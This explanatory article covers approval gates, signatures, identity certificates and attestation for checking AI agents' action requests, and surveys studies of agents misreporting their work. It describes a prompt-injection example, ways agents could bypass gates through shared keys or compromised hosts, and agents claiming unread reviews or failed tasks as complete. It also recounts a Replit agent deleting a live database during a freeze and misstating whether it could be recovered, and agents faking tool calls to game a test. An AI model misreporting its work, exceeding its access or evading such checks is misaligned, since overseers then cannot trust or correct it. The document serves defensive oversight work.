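# Verifying what an AI agent submits for approval instead of trusting its own account

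## What an agent submits for approval and what can be checked

An AI agent is a language model joined to an ordinary program that acts on the model's output. The model only produces text. When that text takes the form of a tool call, such as reading a database record or sending an email, the program runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next step. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), which presents a design for controlling such actions, lists refunds, credential management and changes to cloud infrastructure among the tasks agents already perform in production.

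Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many systems put an approval step between the agent and the outside world. The agent submits an action package, which holds the proposed action, a trace (the record of reasoning, tool calls and results said to have led to it) and metadata describing the context, such as what the user asked for. Separate software, called the gate, reads the package and returns a verdict of allow, review or deny. Review usually means that a person looks at the package. The verdict has to come before the action. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that a later verdict can only report what the agent did, not control it.

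A simple set-up is weak because the agent fills in the whole package, so approval depends on the agent's own account. This is a practical worry, because researchers have measured agents reporting work that those agents had not done.

### How a gate decides

*VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a rule-based gate for company agents, describes a proposed action as a list of seven items:

x = ⟨a, o, r, p, c, E, t⟩

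Here a is the identity of the agent, o the operation, r the resource it touches, p the purpose, c the surrounding context, E the submitted evidence and t the time. Each rule has a condition, a verdict and a list of the kinds of evidence it requires. The gate collects every rule whose condition fits x and then decides:

- deny, if any matching rule carries the verdict deny;
- review, if any matching rule carries the verdict review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches at all;
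- allow, in every other case.

Suppose a shop has two rules. One allows refunds of up to 100 dollars when the package contains an order record. The other denies a refund on any order that has already had one. A request with an order record and no earlier refund is allowed. If the order record is missing, the request goes to review. A request to change a delivery address also goes to review, since neither rule covers addresses. A request for an order with an earlier refund matches both rules and is denied, because denial takes precedence.

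These are sensible rules, but the formula doesn't specify who wrote E and c. An agent that wrote both could make up the order record and leave out the earlier refund, and the formula would still give "allow".

### The refund on order 4417

Take a support agent at that shop. A customer complains, and the agent asks to refund 80 dollars on order 4417. Its package looks like this:

```
{
  "action":   {"operation": "refund", "order": "4417",
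               "amount": 80, "currency": "USD"},
  "trace":    ["Looked up order 4417: delivered, 80 dollars paid.",
               "The refund is within policy."],
  "metadata": {"agent": "support-agent-02",
               "request": "Order 4417 arrived broken, I want my money back.",
               "policy": "refunds-v12",
               "risk": "low"}
}
```

The agent writes only part of what it submits for approval and passes on the rest from several other parties, although the submission reads like a form with one author.

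| Part | Who writes it in a simple set-up | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | The model | Wrong order number or wrong amount |
| Trace: the order lookup | The order database produces the result; the agent retells it | No lookup took place, or the result changed on the way |
| Trace: the reasoning | The model | The written reasons did not drive the decision |
| Agent identity | The agent's program, from a settings file | Another program sends the same name |
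| Customer's request | The customer; the agent copies or paraphrases it | The customer asked for a replacement and never mentioned money |
| Policy version | The agent's program | Version 12 is out of date |
| Risk rating | The model | The agent is grading its own request |

An agent's account can be false through simple error, without any bad intent. The model may confuse order 4417 with 4471, or write "looked up order 4417" when it didn't, because support transcripts usually contain such a line.

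Injected instructions are a second route. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection, in which hostile text reaches the model through its tools and steers what it does. The customer might attach a PDF with a line telling support systems to rate all refunds as low risk. The paper connects this to the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which a caller tricks a program with more authority into misusing that authority. Here the agent is the deputy, because it can issue refunds and the customer cannot.

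A compromised program can make the account false even when the model is working properly. If an attacker has altered the software that runs the tool calls, the database can return "not delivered" and the model can receive "delivered". The model's later reasoning is then sound but based on a false fact. The last cause is deception, where the model gives a false account because that account gets the refund approved.

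Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, lists much the same causes, plus misconfiguration and faulty tool integration, and concludes that an agent's reports about itself are useful but insufficient. The gate cannot distinguish these causes using only the package, because a mistaken lookup line and a dishonest one are identical. So it makes sense to start with where each part of the package came from and consider the agent's motives later.

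### What a gate can check, and what it cannot

Origin is the party or component that produced a part. The lookup result should come from the order database, and the complaint should come from the customer. Integrity means that the part has not changed since its producer issued it.

A part can be authentic and unaltered but still mislead because it is old. For example, last month's database record of order 4417 doesn't show a refund made last week. A gate therefore also needs to check freshness, meaning that the part belongs to this request and is not an old one presented again.

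Completeness, meaning that nothing relevant is missing, is much harder. A gate can inspect what it has received, but an omission leaves nothing to inspect. Brömme's answer is to compare the record with an independent list of what should be there:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that the rules require, and M is the number of those events that have a validated record. Suppose every refund requires a customer message, an order lookup, a refund-history check and a policy check. If the package for order 4417 has validated records for all but the refund-history check, C is M/N, or 0.75, and the gate can detect that a record is missing. The list of required events must not come from the records themselves. If the agent supplies the list and leaves out the history check, N falls from four to three, M stays at three, and C rises to 1. Even if nobody has manipulated the list, a score of 1 covers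 only the events that somebody thought to include.

A record can have all of these properties and still be false, or in Brömme's phrase, "integrity-verifiable but semantically false". For example, if a courier scans the wrong parcel, the order database may show the kettle as delivered while it is still in a van. That record would pass every check of origin, integrity and freshness.

Whether an action is permitted is also separate from whether the evidence for it is true. Everything in the package could be true and the refund still forbidden, for example because the shop's limit for automated refunds is 50 dollars. If the shop instead permits refunds on any complaint, a customer who lies about a broken item gets an allowed refund on a request that is authentic and unaltered but false. The gate can use evidence checks to decide which inputs deserve weight, but it still needs a policy for what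 to do with them.

### Digests, codes and signatures

The basic tool is the digest, a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input produces a completely different digest. A gate that holds the digest of an order record can later confirm that a record it receives is the same one.

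"The same" means the same bytes, and this causes trouble, because software can write identical content in several ways. Here is the refund twice, in JSON, the text format that most web services use to exchange data:

```
{"operation":"refund","order":"4417","amount":80,"currency":"USD"}
{"order":"4417","operation":"refund","currency":"USD","amount":80.00}
```

Any clerk would read these two lines as the same refund, but the first is 66 bytes long and the second 69, so SHA-256 gives them unrelated digests. *RFC 9530* (Polli and Pardue), the internet standard for sending digests with web messages, includes a real example in which the digest of a small JSON object begins with RK/0qy18 when the object is sent as plain text and d435Qo+n when it is sent compressed. A gate that compared raw digests would raise frequent false alarms.

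The cure is a canonical form, one agreed way of writing the data as bytes. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, give the usual recipe for JSON. Strip the spaces between elements, write every number in one fixed style (4.50 becomes 4.5), sort the field names, and encode the result as UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. Both refunds then come out as

```
{"amount":80,"currency":"USD","operation":"refund","order":"4417"}
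```

and give one digest. The quotation marks around the order number are there for a reason. The scheme stores numbers with limited precision, so two very long order numbers written as plain numbers could round to the same value and share a digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text.

A digest alone does not protect data from a deliberate attacker. Hashing needs no secret, so an attacker who changes 80 to 800 can compute a new digest and send that instead, as Polli and Pardue explain. The calculation has to use a secret to tie data to a producer.

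One option is a shared-key code, usually an HMAC. The producer mixes a secret key with the data and hashes the result, and anyone with the same key can repeat the calculation and compare. Connect2id's *The JSON Canonicalisation Scheme (RFC 8785) in action* gives an example where the code for "Hello, world!" begins UtTLGRel. With the same key but no comma in the text, the code begins wATR9kyM. HMACs are fast and simple, but anyone who can check a code can also make one. If the order database and the gate share a key, an auditor who finds a suspicious order record cannot tell which of them produced it.

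A public-key signature removes that ambiguity. The producer keeps a private key for making signatures and publishes a matching public key that can only check them. The gate can then verify the order database's statements but cannot forge them.

Neither method stops someone from resending old signed data, because the signature stays valid. To prevent this, the signer adds an expiry time, a one-time number, or both. For the refund request, the gate picks a random number, the database includes it in the data it signs, and the gate accepts that number only once. Last month's record carries a different number, so the gate rejects it.

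*RFC 9421* (Backman, Richer and Sporny) combines these pieces into a standard for signing web requests, and two of its rules matter for agents. First, the checker must reject a message unless it knows the signing key and trusts it for the purpose at hand, even if the signature is mathematically valid. Second, a signature protects only the parts of the message on its list. An example in the standard signs the path of a web address but not the query string after it, so anyone could alter the query string and the signature would still verify. If a refund service took the amount from the query string, the amount would be unprotected even though the request was signed. To protect the body of a message, the standard relies on a digest, which must also be on the list.

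### When the agent signs its own package

An agent can sign everything it submits with its own key. If the gate checks the signature on a refund package from support-agent-02 and it verifies, the holder of that agent's key signed exactly these bytes. Other programs can't impersonate the agent without its key, and nobody can change the refund from 80 to 800 on the way to the gate without invalidating the signature.

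Signing the line "Looked up order 4417" does not make it more reliable. The agent's program will sign a model's mistake, a risk rating planted by prompt injection, or, if the program is compromised, anything the attacker chooses. The signature only identifies the sender, and it can't reliably do that if someone has stolen the key.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, find the same limit in workload identity, the short-lived credentials that cloud systems issue to running programs. Such a credential proves that a trusted process is connected, but it doesn't guarantee what that process will do next. Hardware attestation can tie a key to a specific piece of software, but that software can still send a false trace.

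*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes receipts in which the governance service's signature covers the agent's own, so later changes to the action or the evaluation can be detected. An investigator can then establish what the gate saw and how it ruled. But if the order lookup never happened, the receipt only shows that the gate accepted a false statement. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) likewise relies on a certificate of the decision and its evidence rather than on the model's report, but the certificate is only as reliable as that evidence.

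### Two conditions

A signature on the order record counts as evidence against the agent's account only if the agent cannot use the signing key, directly or indirectly. If the order database signs any text that the agent's program sends it, the agent can forge records without having the key. The database should sign only what it has read from its own tables.

It must also be impossible to carry out the action except through the gate. Security engineers call such a gate a reference monitor. It checks every access, and the programs it controls cannot alter or bypass it. Tallam traces the idea's two parts to Saltzer and Schroeder's security principles. Complete mediation means checking every access, which Tallam extends to every step an agent takes. Fail-safe defaults mean that nothing proceeds without explicit permission, so a crashed gate blocks refunds.

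*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) combines both conditions in one design. The agent gathers signed statements from independent services whose signing keys it does not have, and it cannot execute the governed action. A central hub checks the statements, then either performs the action itself or issues a narrow, signed permission.

Faramesh treats the second condition in more detail. Its gate treats the model's proposal as untrusted text and converts it to the gate's own canonical form. "Deploy the payments service to production" and two differently worded tool calls for the same deployment all become one structured action with one digest. The gate then evaluates that action against the policy and the current state of the system, and returns permit, defer or deny, which correspond to allow, review and deny. A permit is a signed artifact bound to the digest. The executor, which carries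 out the action, rejects any request without a matching permit. If an agent has a permit for 80 dollars and requests 800, the digests don't match and the executor rejects the request. When a human approves a deferred action, the approval changes the system state, and the gate evaluates the action again before it can run.

Merging different wordings takes judgement, so Fatmi places the software that does it among the parts everyone has to trust. Merging could, for example, block a legitimate refund. By default, an action with a given digest runs only once, which stops an agent from paying twice when it retries. But if order 4417 contained two kettles at 80 dollars each and both broke, the second refund would look identical to the first unless the action named the item or the policy allowed repeats.

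Fatmi tested the enforcement by trying to bypass it. Direct calls to a tool, calls through a different software library, and old permits attached to new requests each failed in all 10,000 attempts. A million duplicate requests produced no double execution, and the gate denied or deferred every time in 200 simulated timeouts and shutdowns. The reported coverage of 0.9993 in normal running is hard to reconcile with these results. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid artifact, so read literally, 0.9993 means seven unauthorised executions in every 10,000 attempts. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests, so the measure probably counted some attempts that the executor refused, but this is not clear from the paper.

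The larger caveat is that the tests ran on a single workstation, against an executor fitted with the check. The design assumes that every executor performs this check. A payment provider's servers don't, and will pay anyone who presents the shop's access key. If that key is in the agent's settings file, the agent can bypass the gate and issue the refund directly. Fatmi advises handing out credentials only after a permit, and only for the authorised action, which in most companies means taking existing keys away from agents. Faramesh can run inside the agent's own process, but Fatmi notes that this mode assumes an honest host. A compromised agent program breaks that assumption, so a shop worried about that case should run the gate on another machine.

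Faramesh reduces the agent's request to a canonical form that keeps the operation, the order and the amount. It discards the model's justification and reasoning, so neither can sway the decision, however persuasive. But the shop's rules depend on whether order 4417 has already been refunded and whether a real order record exists for the request, and neither fact is part of the action. In Faramesh, these facts must come from system state or outside attestations, which someone other than the agent still has to supply.

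## How often agents misreport their own work

Collecting evidence from outside the agent takes effort, so it helps to know how often the agent's own account is wrong. Several research groups measured this in 2026 by comparing agents' reports with the log of their tool calls or with the final state of a database. Most studied the report an agent writes after a task, not a package it sends for approval, but both contain the same kind of statement, such as "I checked every file" or "the refund has gone through".

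### Reviews of unread files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. Agents had to audit a billing service's security, review a cloud infrastructure set-up, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and turn a software team's backlog into a plan. The tasks ranged from 100 to 519 files. The tools worked, the prompts put no pressure on the agents to lie, and each prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

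Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

To measure how much the agents read, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file. A file counted as "touched" if a tool returned even one of those lines to the agent. This measure was lenient, since one such line from a 300-line file in a search result was enough, and files opened by subagents (helpers that the main agent starts) also counted. Even so, 774 runs, or 67.9%, left at least one file untouched.

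An agent that leaves files unread misreports its work only if it hides the gap. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each final report with the list of untouched files. In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, in 213 it did not mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues count the false claims and the omissions as misleading, which gives 80.4% of incomplete runs. Counting only the explicit false claims gives 52.8%.

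| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim | Silent omission | Admitted gap | Misleading share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82.5% |
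| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96.2% |

Grok-4.6 made eight explicit false claims, the fewest of the twelve models, but did not mention the gap in 54 runs. An approval check that detected only false statements would therefore rate it the most honest.

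Smyth and colleagues also planted between one and four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm whose response action had been switched off. In runs where agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file. Most of the difference comes from how much the agents read, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but anyone reading their reports knew that the review was partial, while a manager who approves a release based on a false claim of full review has no such warning.

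Some false statements look like ordinary errors. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof, and in some runs it restated the bad step correctly, certified the proof, and then reported that it had checked the argument line by line. They suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that the model recognises a familiar argument and reproduces the version it expects.

More thorough work only partly reduced misleading reports. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

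The benchmark shows that current models will readily describe a partial review as complete, but its rates do not carry over to everyday office work. The researchers designed its five tasks to strain a thorough reviewer, because simpler file collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly against Claude Opus.

### Claims of success checked against a database

A customer-service agent's claims are easier to check, because the database shows whether a refund was made. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses this kind of check to study false success, where an agent reports completing a task but the system's state shows otherwise. Some of the data comes from 9,876 recorded runs on the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which one program plays the customer and another compares the final database with the state the task should have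 produced. The models in these runs, which include Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are older than those in OverclaimBench.

The agent failed the task in 1,730 of these runs. Advani sorted the failures by matching phrases in the agent's last message, such as "has been cancelled" or "I'm unable to". Human labels agreed with the phrase matching in 91.5% of a 200-run sample.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
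|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. Of all 9,876 runs, 616, or about one in sixteen, were false successes. A retail agent that reports a finished refund is therefore usually right, but when the task has failed, the agent reports success in nearly half of cases.

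In the telecom domain, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state, and false success is very rare. Agents may claim less when someone else can check, but Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only such domain, it produced 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from airline and retail work in other ways. The phrase list may also partly explain the low figure. It includes refund amounts, which appear more often in retail messages than in phone troubleshooting, so it could have missed some telecom claims.

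Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where agents use code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and music. This required no phrase matching, because the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a status field and automated tests check the apps' data. Among 1,879 failed runs with a status, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). The figure excludes two agent designs that always write "success" on finishing, as well as 3,120 runs with no status. The models are also much older, and include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

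### Reports from real coding sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied work that developers wanted done rather than tasks chosen by benchmark designers. They analysed 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public, using a language model to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They kept 16,118 episodes, and in 22.58% of those, the agent had misreported its own work. In one case, a developer asked an agent to confirm that a feature worked, and the agent replied that ten out of ten items were complete. When the developer tried the feature, it gave an error because the database lacked a column.

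The 22.58% is a share of objections, not of sessions, and it leaves out every false report that the developer believed. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of problems fell. But when Tang and colleagues separated agents inside code editors from command-line agents, the growth was no longer statistically significant in either group. Command-line sessions have more of these complaints and became more common over the period, so the shift toward them may account for some of the rise.

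In the same study, a language model first proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass rejected almost half of them for lack of support. The most common reason, in 35.68% of rejections (roughly 4,900), was that the model had flagged an agent for not doing something that the agent might have done outside the chat log. If the log for the refund on order 4417 shows no database lookup, the agent may have skipped it, or the log may not cover database lookups. The gate can conclude that the agent skipped the lookup only if the log is known to be complete.

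Counting the false reports that nobody objects to requires checking reports whether or not a user complained. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this by hand in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using 435 reports sampled from one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). Their criterion is looser than OverclaimBench's because it includes claims that go further than the evidence as well as claims that the evidence contradicts.

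Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them. In 69.3%, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of the previous version. Proof that the upload or the health check happened would not have exposed either mistake. The gate would also have to compare the repository or version in the record with the one in the claim.

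Users describe similar experiences. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. Misrepresentation made up 17.3% of these failures, and false accounts of the agent's own actions made up 10.3%. Reddit users choose what to post about, so the researchers do not treat these shares as measures of how often each failure happens. They also surveyed 73 experienced users, who tended to rate the most serious kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. These users rated false accounts of actions as both serious and hard to spot, which suggests that complaints undercount them.

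### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools, deleted a live database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable.

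The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back, but he tried anyway and recovered it. This account comes from Lemkin's posts, where he also complained that the agent had earlier invented data and reports and lied about a test. TechTarget quotes that complaint. Masad's acknowledgement covers the deletion but not these claims.

Even the usual explanation of the incident comes partly from the agent. It told Lemkin that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, and news reports repeated the word. A language model's description of its own state is weak evidence of why it ran a command. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, gave a more mundane explanation that somebody could check. It said the preview and production versions of the app shared one database, so the agent had direct access to live data during development. Replit responded by automatically separating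 preview from production, a fix that doesn't depend on what the agent says about itself.

### Asking another model to check

A company could have a second language model read the trace and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench, each with five styles of prompt, and measured them by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The highest score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani removed the agent's closing message. With that message left in, it scored 0.58.

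Advani attributes this to judges treating confident wording as evidence of success. Three of the judges rated runs that ended with a claim of completion well above runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened. More information didn't solve the problem. Sonnet scored 0.63 even with the full task specification.

A much simpler classifier, which counts words and pairs of words, did better than the judges, scoring 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. Advani had trained it on labelled examples of real and false success, while the judges had no such training. The classifier learned what false reports tend to look like in one line of business, and its score dropped to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. In a small test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the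 verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20 to 25% of cases.

Two of Advani's other comparisons are less convincing. On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54 and the classifier 0.95, but they were answering different questions. The judges had to say whether the agent completed its task. Every run in that test had failed, so a flawless judge would have answered "no" each time and scored about 0.5. The classifier had been trained to identify which failed agents had claimed success. Advani also reports that flagging the most suspicious 10% of tau2-bench runs catches 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs would catch only 22% of the false successes.

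Judges did better in later work. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models a mix of workable tasks and tasks whose required file was missing or blocked. Judges scored between 0.72 and 0.84 at spotting false reports of completion. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, falsely reported completion in 73.6% of runs with a neutral prompt, but in 33.1% when it was instructed to admit failures.

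The best results came from checking claims one at a time. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, a report and the trace behind it. When they asked only for any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% of them. When they told it to pick out each checkable claim and compare it with the records, for instance by checking which version a test had covered, it caught 87.0%, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers note that the human labels may share some of the detector's errors. Still, Advani's low scores do not show that language models can't do this work.

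A judge of this kind still depends on the trace. If the agent's program writes the trace, the judge can catch statements that contradict it, but not a false trace that matches the agent's statements. Agents have already produced such false records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It examined a 2026 incident in which agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

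### From final reports to approval requests

None of these studies measured how often agents misreport in a package sent for prior approval. The rate could be lower, because a refund request makes only a few claims about one order, whereas OverclaimBench needed long, tedious reviews to elicit misreporting. The rate could also be similar if the cause lies in training, since an agent would carry the habit into approval requests. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards work that looks finished because graders cannot always tell it from work that is finished, but they did not test this. The studies also do not address faithfulness, the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its output.

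None of the measurements depends on whether the agent intended to deceive. OverclaimBench checks only whether the tool calls contradict the report, and Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a trace cannot show intent.

Agents' errors tend to overstate what they finished, and a gate can use this pattern. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. Another 21 reports admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of them. The numbers are small, but they suggest treating claims of completion differently from admissions of incomplete work. If the support agent writes that it could not find the refund history for order 4417, the gate can accept that statement and send the request to review, but it should check the database if the agent writes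 that there was no earlier refund.

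## Proving which agent and software sent the request

The package for order 4417 lists support-agent-02 as its sender, but any program on the shop's network could send that name. The gate can get better evidence of who sent the request, using methods that range from a certificate check, which takes a fraction of a millisecond of computing, to a proof of what the model computed, which takes more than a minute of GPU time.

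### Identity from the connection

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes a control system in which the gate ignores any name written in the request and uses the identity authenticated through the network connection. This is easy to get wrong. If an agent framework forwards the caller's name in a header and the gate relies on that header, the agent can choose its own identity.

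The connection uses mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that secures web pages, where normally only the website proves its identity. In the mutual version the caller does so as well. With the agent's program calling the gate, the handshake goes like this:

1. Each side creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the other the public half. Both can now compute the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot, and they use it to encrypt the rest of the conversation.
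2. The gate sends its certificate, a file that holds its name and public key and the signature of an authority that both sides trust. It also signs a digest of the messages exchanged so far.
3. The agent's program checks the authority's signature on the certificate, then the gate's signature on the messages. Only the holder of the gate's private key could have made the second one.
4. The agent's program sends its own certificate and signs the messages in the same way.
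5. The gate makes the same two checks and takes the caller's name from the certificate.

The signed messages include temporary keys that are new for each handshake, so an attacker gains nothing by replaying an old one. If the package names support-agent-02 but the certificate belongs to invoice-agent-07, the gate treats invoice-agent-07 as the sender.

All this depends on which programs get certificates. Otsuka and colleagues describe a widely used system in which a standard called SPIFFE defines names for running programs and software called SPIRE issues their certificates. A SPIRE process on each machine inspects any program that requests one. It checks the user account the program runs under, the digest of its container image (the packaged software it started from) and details of the cloud machine, and issues the certificate only if these match a registered entry. Another program on the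 same machine therefore can't get support-agent-02's certificate just by requesting it. In the *Five Primitives* system, certificates expire within minutes, so an operator can revoke one by not renewing it.

Most of the added work is in set-up. Each agent needs a helper process beside it to fetch and renew certificates, which means an extra container, shared storage, a registration entry and a change to how the company deploys the agent. *Five Primitives* calls this the largest obstacle to adoption its developers have met. Many companies are far from adopting this approach. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys, which don't distinguish one agent from another.

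Mutual TLS also proves only who is at the other end of one connection. If the support agent's request passes through a tool gateway first, the gate receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. Under a draft internet standard called AIMS, the agent signs each request separately, including its address, the time and a one-time number, so that the proof travels with the request. The draft was unfinished when Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, and its security considerations section still read "TODO Security".

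A larger gap is that authentication doesn't verify the agent's components. *Five Primitives* describes an agent that still authenticates correctly after somebody has replaced one of its software dependencies with a compromised version. A registration that specifies the exact container image would catch a change inside that image, but not one in a component that the agent loads later. Editing a tool's written description can also change the agent's behaviour without any change to the code, because the model reads the description when deciding what to call.

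### Certificates tied to the tool list

Suppose support-agent-02 received its certificate when it could only look up orders and request refunds. Later, somebody installs a plugin that lets it issue gift cards. An ordinary certificate stays valid even though the agent can now do something nobody approved. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that becomes invalid when the agent's tools change.

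The issuer lists every tool with its identifier, its version, a digest of its code and its permissions. It puts the list in canonical form and hashes it:

H_cert = SHA-256(canonical(tool list))

The digest goes into an extra field of an X.509 certificate, the standard format that TLS also uses. When the agent asks for access, the verifier recomputes the digest from the current tool list and refuses access if the two differ. The gift-card plugin adds an entry to the list, which changes the digest, so a person or organisation has to authorise a new certificate. Conversations and customer preferences are not on the list, so everyday use leaves the certificate valid. The certificate also names the agent's model and limits what the agent can delegate to others.

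The checks take negligible computing time. Zhou measured 52 microseconds to hash a list of 100 tools and 97 microseconds to verify a certificate chain. An agent with ten tools that each change weekly needs about 520 certificate operations a year. Zhou suggests reducing these with wildcards, such as accepting any version 2 of a search tool, but wildcards also accept new versions that no one has approved.

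The digest is reliable only if the tool list it is based on is current. Zhou's verification procedure takes that list as an input, and a compromised agent program could supply the old one. A proxy between the agent and its tools can check more reliably because it observes the calls directly. Zhou built one for MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, and it detected both an added tool and a tool with altered code.

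For a closed-source tool, the digest covers only the name, version and interface, so the supplier can change the tool's code without changing the digest. If an agent has a tool that runs shell commands, the certificate correctly records it, but the agent could use that tool to issue gift cards by calling the shop's web service directly, with no new tool on the list.

In one of Zhou's tests, an agent with a valid certificate, the approved tools and the right model name passed every certificate check but returned text that an attacker had written. To catch this, the gate needs evidence about the running software or the model's computation.

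### Attesting the running software

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from other software, including the operating system and the cloud provider's management layer. It can sign a statement of which code runs inside it. Producing and checking this statement is called remote attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes TEEs made by Intel, AMD and ARM.

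Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used a TEE to prove that an agent's response had gone through a particular guardrail, a filter for harmful or false content. Their system lets developers keep the agent itself private. It has three stages:

1. **Measurement.** The developer puts the guardrail inside a public wrapper program, which handles everything that goes into and out of the agent. When the wrapper loads, the TEE computes a digest of it, called m. The private agent loads afterwards, so m doesn't cover it.
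2. **Signing.** The wrapper takes the user's message x and the agent's response r and computes d = Hash(x, r). The TEE then signs a document containing m and d. The signing key belongs to the platform, here Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the developer can't use it.
3. **Verification.** The user computes m from the public source code and d from the message and response, compares both with the document, and checks the AWS signature.

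m won't match if the developer ran a weakened guardrail, and d won't match if the developer swapped the response afterwards. The check on d works only because the wrapper's code is public, so the user can confirm that the wrapper hashes what it processed.

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running in an AWS TEE with GPT-5.1 as its model. Verification detected a modified guardrail in all 10 attempts, a changed byte in the signed document in all 100 attempts, and a changed response in another 100 out of 100. These tests confirm that the digests and signatures work as designed, but they did not include an attack on the TEE itself.

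Running inside the TEE slowed the guardrails and the agent by 25 to 38%, depending on the task. The paper reports an average of 34%, which matches its published timings if each response also includes the time for an attestation. Producing an attestation took 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5 milliseconds, so most of the delay came from encryption and network proxies around the TEE.

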